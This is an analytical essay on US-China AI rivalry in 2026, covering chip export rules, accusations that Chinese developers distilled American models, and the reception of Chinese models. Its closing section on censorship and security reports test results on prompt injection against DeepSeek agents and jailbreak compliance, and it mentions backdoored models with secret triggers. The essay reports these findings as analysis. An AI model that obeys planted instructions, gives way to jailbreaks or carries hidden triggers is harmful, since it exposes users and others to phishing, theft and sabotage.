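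In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented H200 sales to China as good for American leadership in AI. In November, when it issued a rule on remote access, it wrote that it wanted to "undermine" Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips. The two rules contradict each other less than these statements suggest, because the January rule limited volume and customers and excluded Blackwell, while foreign data centres could offer Chinese companies newer chips with few such conditions. Still, the emphasis had clearly changed, though perhaps not at BIS itself. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) unusually attributes the writing of the agency's own rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

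The November rule is hard to reconcile with the argument that sales create useful dependence. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia depends on American technology more than one that owns H200s in Shanghai, because its access can end without anyone recovering the chips. Renting out chips therefore served the goal of dependence better than selling them. The administration has now used that leverage, or at least threatened to, which gives Chinese companies another reason to prefer chips that Washington cannot take away.

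Early reports suggest that the leverage was real. On 26 November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute. Zhipu (Z.ai) had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, and then hoped to finish it by the end of the year, but the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, it released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model a quarter the size.

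Zhipu's delay is weak evidence about chips because the company was already behind schedule when the rule took effect, and one of the sources blamed this partly on American developers' defences against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Moonshot's longer interval is a forecast that assumes a complete loss of access, which might not happen if BIS grants licences. Even so, these reports fit Amodei's view of compute better than Huang's view of controls. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also described Chinese developers as under sudden and serious pressure. The case for denying chips will look much weaker if Moonshot's next major model comes out on time and close to the American frontier despite a real loss of overseas compute.

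### The December compromise

Lawmakers had meanwhile begun to examine how China got access to American chips, which helped the measures in the defence bill. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include three chip bills, the last approval they needed. A senior House Republican released the full text on 8 December, and Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote on it within days.

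The bill would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. It would also make companies track their chips to prevent smuggling, and require the Commerce Department to introduce licences for remote access. The third measure, the MATCH Act, would push allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, thinks it is softer than the original version but would still block several important tools that China can buy today.

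The MATCH Act's equipment restrictions may matter more than the dispute over H200 sales. Supporters of sales worry that China will learn to make its own chips, and restricting the machines it needs addresses that worry directly, without supplying any compute. Someone who accepts Sacks's premise about dependence could therefore support the act. However, foreign toolmakers would lose sales, and China would try harder to build its own machines.

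The bill's supporters settled for much less than a ban on the H200. Mast had introduced the original bill after Trump approved the chip for China. The version in the defence bill would write Trump's January rule into law. Commerce could still license H200s, but only case by case, and it would have to certify to Congress that each sale would not reduce American supply, break the rules on users or allow unauthorised remote access.

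Banks nevertheless invoked the race when he presented the result, saying, "We are in a Super Intelligence arms race with the Chinese Communist Party." Under an executive order, "Super Intelligence" now replaces "artificial intelligence" in federal documents. The bill would also require the Commerce Department to write an "American Super Intelligence Victory Strategy", WBIW reported. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, so if the bill becomes law, a Democratic Congress will be the first to use the bill's new powers for a full term. The Republican sponsors went ahead even though the influencers had warned Republicans about this in January.

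## The accusations that Chinese developers copied American models

In February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of training their models on the answers of American models, a technique known as distillation. The accusation gave supporters of chip controls a way to explain, without weakening their case, how Chinese developers stayed within months of American ones with about a tenth of the compute. By September, three US security agencies were making the same accusation.

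### How distillation works

Suppose a sentence begins "The soup is too". A language model gives every token it knows a probability of coming next, perhaps 60% for "hot", 25% for "salty" and a little for everything else, and then picks one. In the original form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, a "student" model learns to match all of a stronger "teacher" model's probabilities. If the teacher gives token t the probability p(t) and the student gives it q(t), training makes this sum over all tokens as small as possible:

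−Σ p(t) × log q(t)

The student can then learn from a single example that "salty" was a good second choice.

Customers of a closed model get its text but not its full probabilities. A rival that trains on the text can reduce −log q(t) only for the token the teacher picked. The student needs many more examples this way, but with enough text the result is similar, because the teacher picks "salty" a quarter of the time. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, notes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that people now use "distillation" for this second method, though he would rather call it training on synthetic data.

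Developers also have strong models write practice problems or grade a student model's work. But the developers most want the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which American companies usually hide or summarise. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, on worked solutions from three American models. Its accuracy on school-level word problems rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%, while training on questions and final answers alone raised it only to 3%. Summaries of the reasoning also helped, but less than the full version. On a harder mathematics test, the model scored only 12% to 16% after training on worked solutions, against 11% after training on final answers alone. A model this small also has far more to learn from a frontier model than Kimi or Qwen does.

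Distillation is a routine technique. Even Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the post with the best-known accusations, calls it "widely used and legitimate", and American developers regularly distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Lambert credits this practice for a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was better than the larger Opus.

The dispute is about permission. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' output to build competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid it without consent, according to a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Breaking a supplier's terms is not necessarily a crime, and Reuters states that distillation is not illegal. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global (2026) that American companies lobbied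 instead of suing because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines the practice. Lambert recalls that American academics worried about the same terms in 2022 and 2023, but that nobody took action against smaller developers.

### The disclosures of February 2026

In a memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American research and said it had linked some of the activity to DeepSeek employees' accounts, according to the Taipei Times. OpenAI had suspected DeepSeek since the release of R1 a year earlier. Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, responded that the Chinese Communist Party's playbook was to "steal, copy, and kill".

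Google's security researchers reported the same day that they had seen more than 100,000 prompts aimed at copying Gemini's reasoning. They blamed "private-sector companies", according to Fox News.

Anthropic followed with a much more specific post on 23 February, accusing three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is one request and its answer. The last column of the table below is based on Lambert's assumption that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens.

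| Company | Exchanges | Skills it sought, according to Anthropic | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, safe replies to politically sensitive questions | 1.5 to 4 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic work, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use | 130 to 325 billion |

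Anthropic listed DeepSeek first, although DeepSeek accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges. MiniMax, which few Americans had heard of, accounted for nearly 80%. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

### What the exchanges were worth

Lambert estimates the total at roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. His team used about 20 billion for Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from examples of good answers, and he thinks ten times as many would have been reasonable. So Moonshot and MiniMax could have improved their models noticeably. DeepSeek's share was too small to matter much, and Lambert suspects that a small team was running an experiment. But these conclusions depend on a guess about the average length of an exchange. If it was only 1,000 tokens, the three companies together would have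 collected less text than Olmo 3's fine-tuning used.

Even at the higher figure, Lambert does not consider distillation crucial. A teacher's answers sometimes make a student worse, for reasons researchers do not fully understand, so using them well takes research. More importantly, developers now get much of a model's ability from reinforcement learning, in which the model must attempt problems itself and training strengthens whatever worked. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argues that copied text is most useful for getting a model started in a new field, and that it is becoming less important as developers do more reinforcement learning.

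The February counts soon looked small. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, lists far larger ones:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
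| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba's exchanges alone come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens under Lambert's assumption, so the argument that the amounts were modest no longer holds for every company, though his argument about reinforcement learning still does. The totals also include a lot besides training examples. Alibaba had Claude help with its AI research, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented its answers as their own models' work, and kept some of the exchanges for training.

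The new figures also undercut a popular explanation of which developers distil. Before the report came out, the newsletter Interconnected, whose writer had visited most of China's leading developers, argued that independent start-ups did it because they lacked data. China has no equivalent of the American firms that pay engineers and other professionals to write training examples, whereas companies like Alibaba can draw on their other businesses. Yet Alibaba turned out to be the heaviest user by far. The newsletter also claimed that ending distillation would set China back only temporarily because it could build such a data industry, and that may still be right.

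### Whether copying is the main reason the gap narrowed

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models since at least late 2024. They named the three companies from Anthropic's February post as well as Alibaba, StepFun and Zhipu. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy in a joint advisory quoted by CyberScoop. A US official later told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

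The advisory names the American models that each company allegedly copied, but some of the details do not fit such a strong conclusion. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists DeepSeek's alleged sources for V3 and R1. Most of them, including GPT-5 and every Claude model on the list, came out after the original R1, so they could only have helped with later versions.

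The agencies also wrote that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert had already doubted this because the two models came out so close together. Anthropic's September report describes the campaigns as aimed at its Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is one that Zhipu abandoned. The agencies may have had other evidence, but they did not publish it. They also inferred, without showing direct evidence, that the Chinese government probably knew what the companies were doing.

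The November Reuters investigation provides evidence independent of the American companies. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, made 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used them to further train an Alibaba model. In 2025 Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese. In the government documents, officials encouraged distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but did not tell anyone to distil American models.

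This shows that the practice is common and that Chinese researchers have often been open about it. It is much weaker evidence about the best Chinese models, because the projects were small and mostly produced specialised or smaller systems. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

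Copying probably saved Chinese developers time on particular skills, especially agentic coding, but nobody has shown publicly that it did more than their own engineering to narrow the gap. If copying were the main reason, the gap should have shrunk quickly as copying grew. Anthropic counted more than eleven times as many exchanges in September as in February, but on Epoch's index the Chinese lag shortened by only a month or two between January and July. This is a rough test, because Anthropic may have got better at detection and text collected in the summer might not affect a model until the winter. Copying may also have stopped the gap from widening while American companies bought more chips.

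### Anthropic's argument for chip controls

Anthropic used its February post to defend export controls, as a commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai pointed out. Anthropic argued that Chinese progress does not prove the controls failed, because that progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It added that copying on a large scale takes advanced chips, so restricting chips also restricts copying. The public evidence for the argument's four premises varies widely.

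| Premise | Public evidence | What rests on the accusers' word |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies collected Claude's answers on a large scale | Some Chinese models call themselves Claude; Chinese papers describe training on other American models | The number of exchanges and which companies were responsible |
| The answers made their models much better | Experiments on small models | Anthropic's own tests, for which it gives no figures |
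| Without copying, Chinese developers under chip controls would be much further behind | None that separates copying from other causes | US officials' assessment |
| Copying on this scale takes advanced chips | Estimates of training costs, which suggest that it takes few | Anthropic's statement |

The first premise is very likely true. Anthropic says it traced the activity through network addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies, but it published only its conclusions, not the records. Chinese models often call themselves Claude, and Lambert thinks this is more likely because their developers trained them on Claude's output than because they learned from text about Claude on the open web. The agencies' advisory adds some support, but it is not entirely independent because, according to Caixin Global, OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed hard for the investigation.

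The argument depends most on its third premise, which has the least evidence to support it. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), which favours sanctions on the companies, concedes that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular developer.

The fourth is doubtful for the copying itself. American chips produce the answers, so the Chinese company needs chips of its own only to train on them. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token on all 400 billion tokens of Lambert's higher estimate would take:

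6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> = 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations

A thousand good chips could do that in about a week. This is roughly 4% of the compute Epoch estimates Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5. The reinforcement learning that follows needs far more compute, but developers need that whether or not they copy.

The second half of Anthropic's argument is therefore in tension with the first. The more a model can improve by training on copied answers, the less compute its developer needs and the less chip controls can achieve. A shortage of chips also gives companies a reason to copy, because distillation, as Lambert describes it, is a shortcut to more compute. If he is right that reinforcement learning matters more, chips matter more too, but then copying explains less of China's progress. Lambert thinks restricting chip sales would have far more effect than trying to stop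 distillation, so he agrees with Anthropic about chips but rejects much of its reasoning.

People can believe the accusation without supporting chip controls. David Sacks said in 2025 that there was "substantial evidence" DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, and he still argued for selling chips to China.

### Washington's response and Beijing's reply

In April both Congress and the White House took up the accusations. Members of the House introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on the 15th, according to The Next Web, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later. The bill would give the government 180 days to identify foreign companies that had extracted capabilities from American models, along with anyone who had helped them, and would require it to publish their names. Officials would then vote on whether to add them to the Entity List. The president could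 also choose to freeze their American assets. Just Security considers this discretion an advantage because it leaves something to bargain with.

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mainly Chinese actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He promised to share intelligence with AI companies, help them develop defences and explore ways to hold the culprits accountable. He also conceded that distilled models do not match the originals' full abilities, the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* reported. The next day the State Department told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

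Lawfare doubted that any of this would frighten Chinese developers. In *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the think tank IAPS wanted the White House to go further and tie its distillation policy to chip access. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) proposes adding the three companies to the Entity List first, then sanctioning the individuals and services involved, and finally cutting the companies off from the American financial system. China could retaliate by restricting rare earth exports, as it has done before. The first step also has a poor record, since Zhipu was already on the list when, by Anthropic's account, it copied Claude on a large scale in June 2026.

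The case for government action rests partly on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI warn that a distilled model does not inherit the safeguards that stop the original from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic adds that in its own tests distillation passed on some dangerous abilities even when the copied text contained little about those subjects. The concern is real, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, whether or not its developer copied another model.

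American companies disagreed about the issue. On 24 July Nvidia's Jensen Huang published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, urging lawmakers not to confuse a standard way of building models with unlawful data collection. Most of the signatories benefit from open models or from selling the hardware that runs them. Microsoft's signature is more surprising because it had helped OpenAI investigate DeepSeek in 2025. In August Meta released an open-weight model and highlighted its use of distillation.

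Chinese officials gave different answers in private and in public. Reuters reported that at a meeting in Chengdu in July, they told the US Commerce Department that distillation was a standard technique but that they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, though they made no firm commitments. After the September advisory, the Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless, said American companies do the same thing and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese developers, according to Chen and Li (2026) in the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. Saying that everyone distils defends the practice but does not address the specific claims about fraudulent accounts.

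### The charge of hypocrisy

American developers trained their own models on huge amounts of other people's writing, often without asking. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, responded to Anthropic's post by calling the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". In its report on the accusations, Fortune (2026) brought up Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, which came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. In 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect its right to train on copyrighted work without permission, and a year later it asked Congress for help because DeepSeek was training on its models' answers.

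Just Security replies that the two cases differ. The Chinese companies used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get something the seller had refused them, while authors can sue American developers and sometimes win. It also argues that the government has its own interest in keeping advanced AI away from the Chinese military, however the American companies behaved.

The point about fraud is a good one, but it applies more to how the Chinese companies got the answers than to what they did with them. A Chinese developer that bought the same text openly would still be breaking Anthropic's rules, and it is hard to see why training on a book without consent should be fair use while training on a chatbot's answer is theft. Critics who object on security grounds avoid this problem, but only by giving up the claim that the American companies were wronged. They then have to show that copied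 answers help the Chinese military, and that depends on how much the answers improve the models.

### The companies' new safeguards

By September Anthropic had added identity checks for suspicious accounts and automatic detection of large-scale copying. Claude now summarises its reasoning before it responds, which makes the text less useful for training another model. *The Distillation Game* suggests that this will reduce the benefits of copying but not eliminate them. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up trying to learn hacking skills from Fable because of its safeguards and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which it thought were less well protected. When one company improves its defences, copiers may simply move to a competitor's models.

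That is a reason for American developers to share information, but they have been reluctant to do so for fear of breaking antitrust law. Just Security recommends that the Justice Department issue guidance saying that narrow cooperation is legal, as it did for cybersecurity in 2014.

The September advisory suggests a more aggressive defence, giving suspected copiers worse answers without telling them. SecureWorld points out that a heavy business user can look much like a copier, so honest customers may start to wonder whether they are getting the model they paid for. Lambert doubts that developers can stop distillation without withdrawing their best models from general sale, and selling access to those models is a large part of their business. Anthropic said in September that it had seen no attempts to distil its restricted Mythos models. Some Chinese developers reported delays in November,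 but the United States tightened access to rented chips at the same time, so the delays do not show how well the safeguards work.

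## How Americans and Chinese received new Chinese models

The suspicion that Chinese developers copy American models goes back to R1, which DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. R1's reception set the pattern for later Chinese releases. It was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek presented it as equal to OpenAI's o1 and let anyone download the weights.

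On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value because investors feared that efficient models would need fewer chips. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told his colleagues that people were calling R1 a "Sputnik moment" for AI, as Liu and Widder recount in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (2026). Sputnik was the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 convinced many Americans that they had fallen behind. President Trump spoke of a "wake-up call", according to Brown's *China’s DeepSeek illustrates how AI is shaping our political norms*. Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of the defence contractor Palantir, told Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China", as Povolny (2025) reports in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*.

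China's state news agency, Xinhua, celebrated R1 as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China in the lead. ThePrint found that Chinese commentators treated it as proof of national strength, especially because it came after American chip controls.

### What the first reports got wrong

Much of the alarm came from a single figure, $5.6 million, which many people took to be the full cost of R1. DeepSeek had published it a month earlier in its technical report on V3, the model from which it made R1. The calculation is simple:

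2.788 million chip-hours × $2 per chip-hour ≈ $5.6 million

The number of chip-hours is believable. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Each chip therefore had to sustain roughly 330 trillion operations a second, which is normal for such hardware.

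But $5.6 million is only what it would have cost to rent the chips for V3's final training run. DeepSeek said openly that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries, the tens of millions of dollars it would have cost to buy the 2,048 H800 chips, and the extra training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later put at only $294,000.

Many commentators then compared the $5.6 million with the billions that American companies spend in total. Amodei offered a fairer comparison that month, writing that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. By his figures, DeepSeek's training run was several times cheaper than Anthropic's, not hundreds of times, though he had an interest in playing down a competitor's achievement. He considered V3 roughly in line with the trend of falling costs.

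Before R1, DeepSeek released V2.5 in September 2024, a preview of R1 in November and V3 on 26 December (DeepSeek, 2026). The information that frightened investors had already been public for a month when they sold their shares.

Asia Times reported a prediction that R1 would begin a "slow unwinding of the AI bet" in the West. Instead, American developers bought far more chips, and by October 2025 Nvidia was worth $5 trillion. In January 2026, the German broadcaster DW still described R1 in *Where is the US-China AI 'race' heading in 2026?* (2026) as a case of China matching American models for a fraction of the money.

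Both sides of the dispute over chip controls also cited R1. Amodei argued that it made the controls more important, while Chinese state media argued that it had shown them to be useless. R1 was a poor test of either claim, because it showed what a good team could do with H800s, which the first rules had allowed, and very little about what stricter rules would achieve.

### One chip, four readings

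Liu and Widder studied these disagreements systematically by comparing how four groups discussed DeepSeek in the months after R1's release: US officials, Chinese state media, users of the American forum Reddit and users of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They organised the comparison around three themes that each connect a physical thing to a political story, namely sovereignty (a chip), scale (a data centre) and openness (a file of model weights).

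Their clearest result concerns the H800. They summarised the dominant view of the chip in each set of texts:

| Group | What the chip meant | What the view was based on |
|---|---|---|
| US government | A chokepoint that leaks | DeepSeek did well with chips Nvidia had weakened for China, and officials suspected that restricted ones were reaching it through Singapore |
| Chinese state media | A blockade that failed | The same success, as proof that sanctions force Chinese companies to innovate |
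| Reddit users | Nvidia's stock price | The loss of 27 January |
| Zhihu users | A continuing tie to Nvidia's CUDA software | DeepSeek's software still depended on it |

All four views could be true at once. A control can leak, fail to stop a particular company and still leave that company dependent on American software. The Zhihu engineers, many of whom were cheering for DeepSeek, made the least dramatic point, which has held up well. Fifteen months later, DeepSeek released V4, which it had adapted to run on Huawei's chips, but US officials said the company had still trained the model on Nvidia's.

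Liu and Widder found that neither government took an efficient model as a sign that scale might matter less. American officials argued that competition from efficient Chinese models made new power plants and data centres more urgent. That argument has some logic, because a company with ten times as many chips can also use a method that gets more out of each chip.

Chinese publications also made openness part of a national story. A Xinhua article from February 2025 described Chinese companies as former beneficiaries of open-source software that now contributed to it and were breaking through a "technology blockade". The editors of the Beijing Cultural Review, a Chinese journal, went further and contrasted DeepSeek's "human-centered" approach with America's runaway tech capital, in an essay translated in ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*. Some of DeepSeek's staff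 hold a version of this view. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu, who wants the best AI to be open and cheap for everyone and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make it so.

Liu and Widder argue that officials use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the results as proof that the race is real. They conclude that the race is not simply a fact for commentators to describe, and that "who is winning?" is the wrong question. Within days of the crash, the writer Drew Breunig had made a related point in *DeepSeek as a Power Object* (2025). He borrowed the term "power object" from the scholar Donna Haraway for something that people recognise as important but don't fully understand, so they project their own worries onto it.

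The four readings are good evidence that people interpreted the same chip differently. They are weaker evidence that there is no race, since the time it takes a Chinese model to match an American one can be measured regardless of what people call it. The comparison is also limited because many Reddit users are not American and Zhihu operates under Chinese censorship, so neither site shows what a whole public thinks. The official sources differ too, because Xinhua speaks for one party, while American politicians often disagree with one another. Labeling each group by its dominant view also hides disagreement within it.

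### The releases of early 2026

Chinese developers released major models almost every month in early 2026. Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 on 27 January. In February, around the Lunar New Year, Zhipu released GLM-5, MiniMax released M2.5, Alibaba released Qwen3.5 and ByteDance released Seedance 2.0, which generates video. Asia Society (2026) described a surge in Chinese AI that went well beyond DeepSeek. Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 were out by late April, and on 24 April DeepSeek finally released a preview of V4.

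Moonshot called Kimi K2.5 the most powerful open-source model to date. Epoch's index supported that claim but placed the model about six months behind the best American one. Programmers used K2.5, and Cursor built Composer 2 on it, but when Cursor released Composer 2 in March, it acknowledged this only after a user noticed. In Washington, Moonshot attracted less attention for K2.5 than for being one of the companies that Anthropic accused in February of copying.

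Seedance 2.0 drew a stronger reaction outside the industry. A realistic clip of Brad Pitt and Tom Cruise fighting spread widely, film studios threatened to sue, and American senators called for ByteDance to shut the model down, according to Gul. ByteDance paused the model's release abroad. These reactions had little to do with who was ahead, since people could see for themselves what the model did and the studios could have made the same copyright complaint about an American product.

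DeepSeek made two different claims about V4. In its announcement, it said that V4-Pro, the larger of two versions, was "rivaling the world's top closed-source models". In its technical paper, it said that the model trailed the best ones by about three to six months. CAISI put the lag at about eight months, but also found V4 to be the strongest Chinese model it had tested, about 200 points above Kimi K2.5 on CAISI's scale, as Digital Today reported.

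American experts mostly reacted to the measured gap. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), three fellows of the think tank agreed that V4 trailed the American frontier, and two of them put the lead at about seven months. They recommended quite different policies:

- Chris McGuire argued that V4 showed the chip controls were working, and that closing their loopholes could stretch the lead to years.
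- Michael Horowitz thought the size of the gap was the wrong question, because a cheap model that anyone can download may spread faster than a better one.
- Jessica Brandt saw V4 partly as a product of copying and proposed sanctions on the companies responsible.

McGuire's best evidence is DeepSeek's admission that it lacked the chips to serve V4-Pro to most customers. But the overall argument resembles the one officials made about R1. In 2025 officials took a strong Chinese model as evidence that the controls leaked and the United States should tighten them. In 2026 McGuire took a weaker model as evidence that the controls worked, and reached the same conclusion about tightening them. Both arguments could be right, since a leaky control can still do some good. However, supporters of controls can learn very little from the quality of a Chinese model about whether they are wrong. Chinese state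 media have the same problem in reverse, because they can treat any good model as proof that sanctions failed.

Horowitz's essay gets the capability gap right but overstates DeepSeek's role in the activity Anthropic alleged in February. It attributes all 24,000 fake accounts and 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek. Anthropic had given those figures as totals for three companies, and DeepSeek, by far the most famous of the three, accounted for about 1% of the exchanges.

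Views of V4's price also depended on the comparison. Horowitz stressed that it cost no more than a quarter as much as American competitors, while McGuire pointed out that V4-Pro cost more than Kimi K2.6 or GLM-5.1. In August, the smaller V4 Flash drew praise for being extremely cheap, and Shen (2026) collected enthusiastic posts about it for the state-run Global Times in *DeepSeek V4 Flash hailed as 'Ferrari at bicycle prices'*. One user reported spending 31 cents on a day of difficult tasks, and said similar tasks had cost $35 the week before with Kimi K3 and similarly priced models. This is one person's experience, and the newspaper chose which posts to include, but engineers can check the costs themselves.

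### American companies that build on Chinese models

Many American companies have quietly adopted Chinese open-weight models. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* says that most American AI start-ups seem to use them somewhere in their products. Sequoia invests in such start-ups and should know them well, but it gives no count. It also cites a report that found 69% of new adaptations of open models were based on Alibaba's Qwen by February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024. That figure covers developers worldwide, and one developer can publish dozens of adaptations.

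American open models are often no substitute for Chinese ones. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, finds that those of Meta, Google and Nvidia lag behind in coding, agentic work and general intelligence. Chinese models also have a legal advantage. Thinking Machines, an American developer, trained its Inkling model from scratch, then used text generated by Kimi K2.5, a model from the Beijing developer Moonshot, to start teaching it how to respond to requests. Sequoia Capital notes that this was lawful, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid competitors to train on their models' answers. If Moonshot did learn from Claude, some of Claude's abilities may have reached Thinking Machines through Kimi's text.

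Jin and colleagues looked for Chinese models in American research and patents. American and Chinese scientists used them at similar rates, and researchers at American companies discussed them in their papers. On GitHub, American developers at first adopted them as quickly as Chinese developers did, but American use levelled off sooner. But Chinese models were almost absent from US patents, while Llama, ChatGPT and Claude appeared often. Jin and colleagues suspect that lawyers and purchasing rules discourage companies from naming Chinese models.

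Cursor's initial silence about Kimi fits that explanation, but timing may account for much of the gap in the patents. US patent applications usually become public 18 months after filing, so most of those public in mid-2026 were filed before R1's release, when few American companies had reason to mention DeepSeek.

A company that downloads a Chinese model can keep using it indefinitely, but it relies on the developer for the next version. According to Sequoia Capital, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models, though they had not announced a policy. If they restricted access, American products built on these models would keep working but gradually fall behind.

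### Censorship and security

Chinese models can censor their answers through an app's filter or because of their training. DeepSeek's own app can block or replace an answer about a sensitive subject. A company that runs the weights on its own computers avoids that filter, but not the effects of training. *Echoes of Power* (2025), a comparison of American and Chinese models on geopolitical questions, found explicit bias in the questions that DeepSeek refused to answer.

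*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) measured the slant in more detail by putting 1,200 questions drawn from Chinese-language news to R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high, each in simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese and English. GPT-4o and human reviewers helped score the 7,200 answers. R1 produced considerably more Chinese state propaganda and more hostility to the United States than o3-mini-high. The bias was strongest in simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, and nearly disappeared in English. An American company that uses R1 to write code in English will therefore rarely encounter it, while Chinese speakers abroad may encounter it often. Using GPT-4o as a scorer weakens the comparison, since it is also an OpenAI model.

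Censorship has not stopped people from using Chinese models. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* recalls that the China scholar Xu Chenggang once doubted that Chinese models could approach ChatGPT's level under censorship. Users can also undo some of the censorship. The American company Perplexity, for example, released a version of R1 retrained to answer questions that the Chinese government censors.

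The security evidence is more worrying for businesses. CAISI tested several DeepSeek models in 2025 and found that agents running on the updated R1 were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents running on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were processing. A criminal could use that weakness to make a company's agent send phishing emails or steal a password. The same model complied with 94% of openly harmful requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. That weakness is mostly a danger to people other than the user, who in this case wants the model to do harm. Both results show that the safeguards are weak, but not that anyone in China deliberately made them so.

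Some critics fear deliberate sabotage. A developer could train a model to behave normally until a secret trigger appears, and experiments have shown that such behaviour can survive further training. Sequoia Capital does not allege that any Chinese model contains such a backdoor, but notes that having the weights is not enough to rule one out. That uncertainty may be acceptable in a shopping app but not in a weapons system. It applies to any model whose training the user cannot inspect, although a rival government has more reason than most to exploit it.

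### Bans and American alternatives

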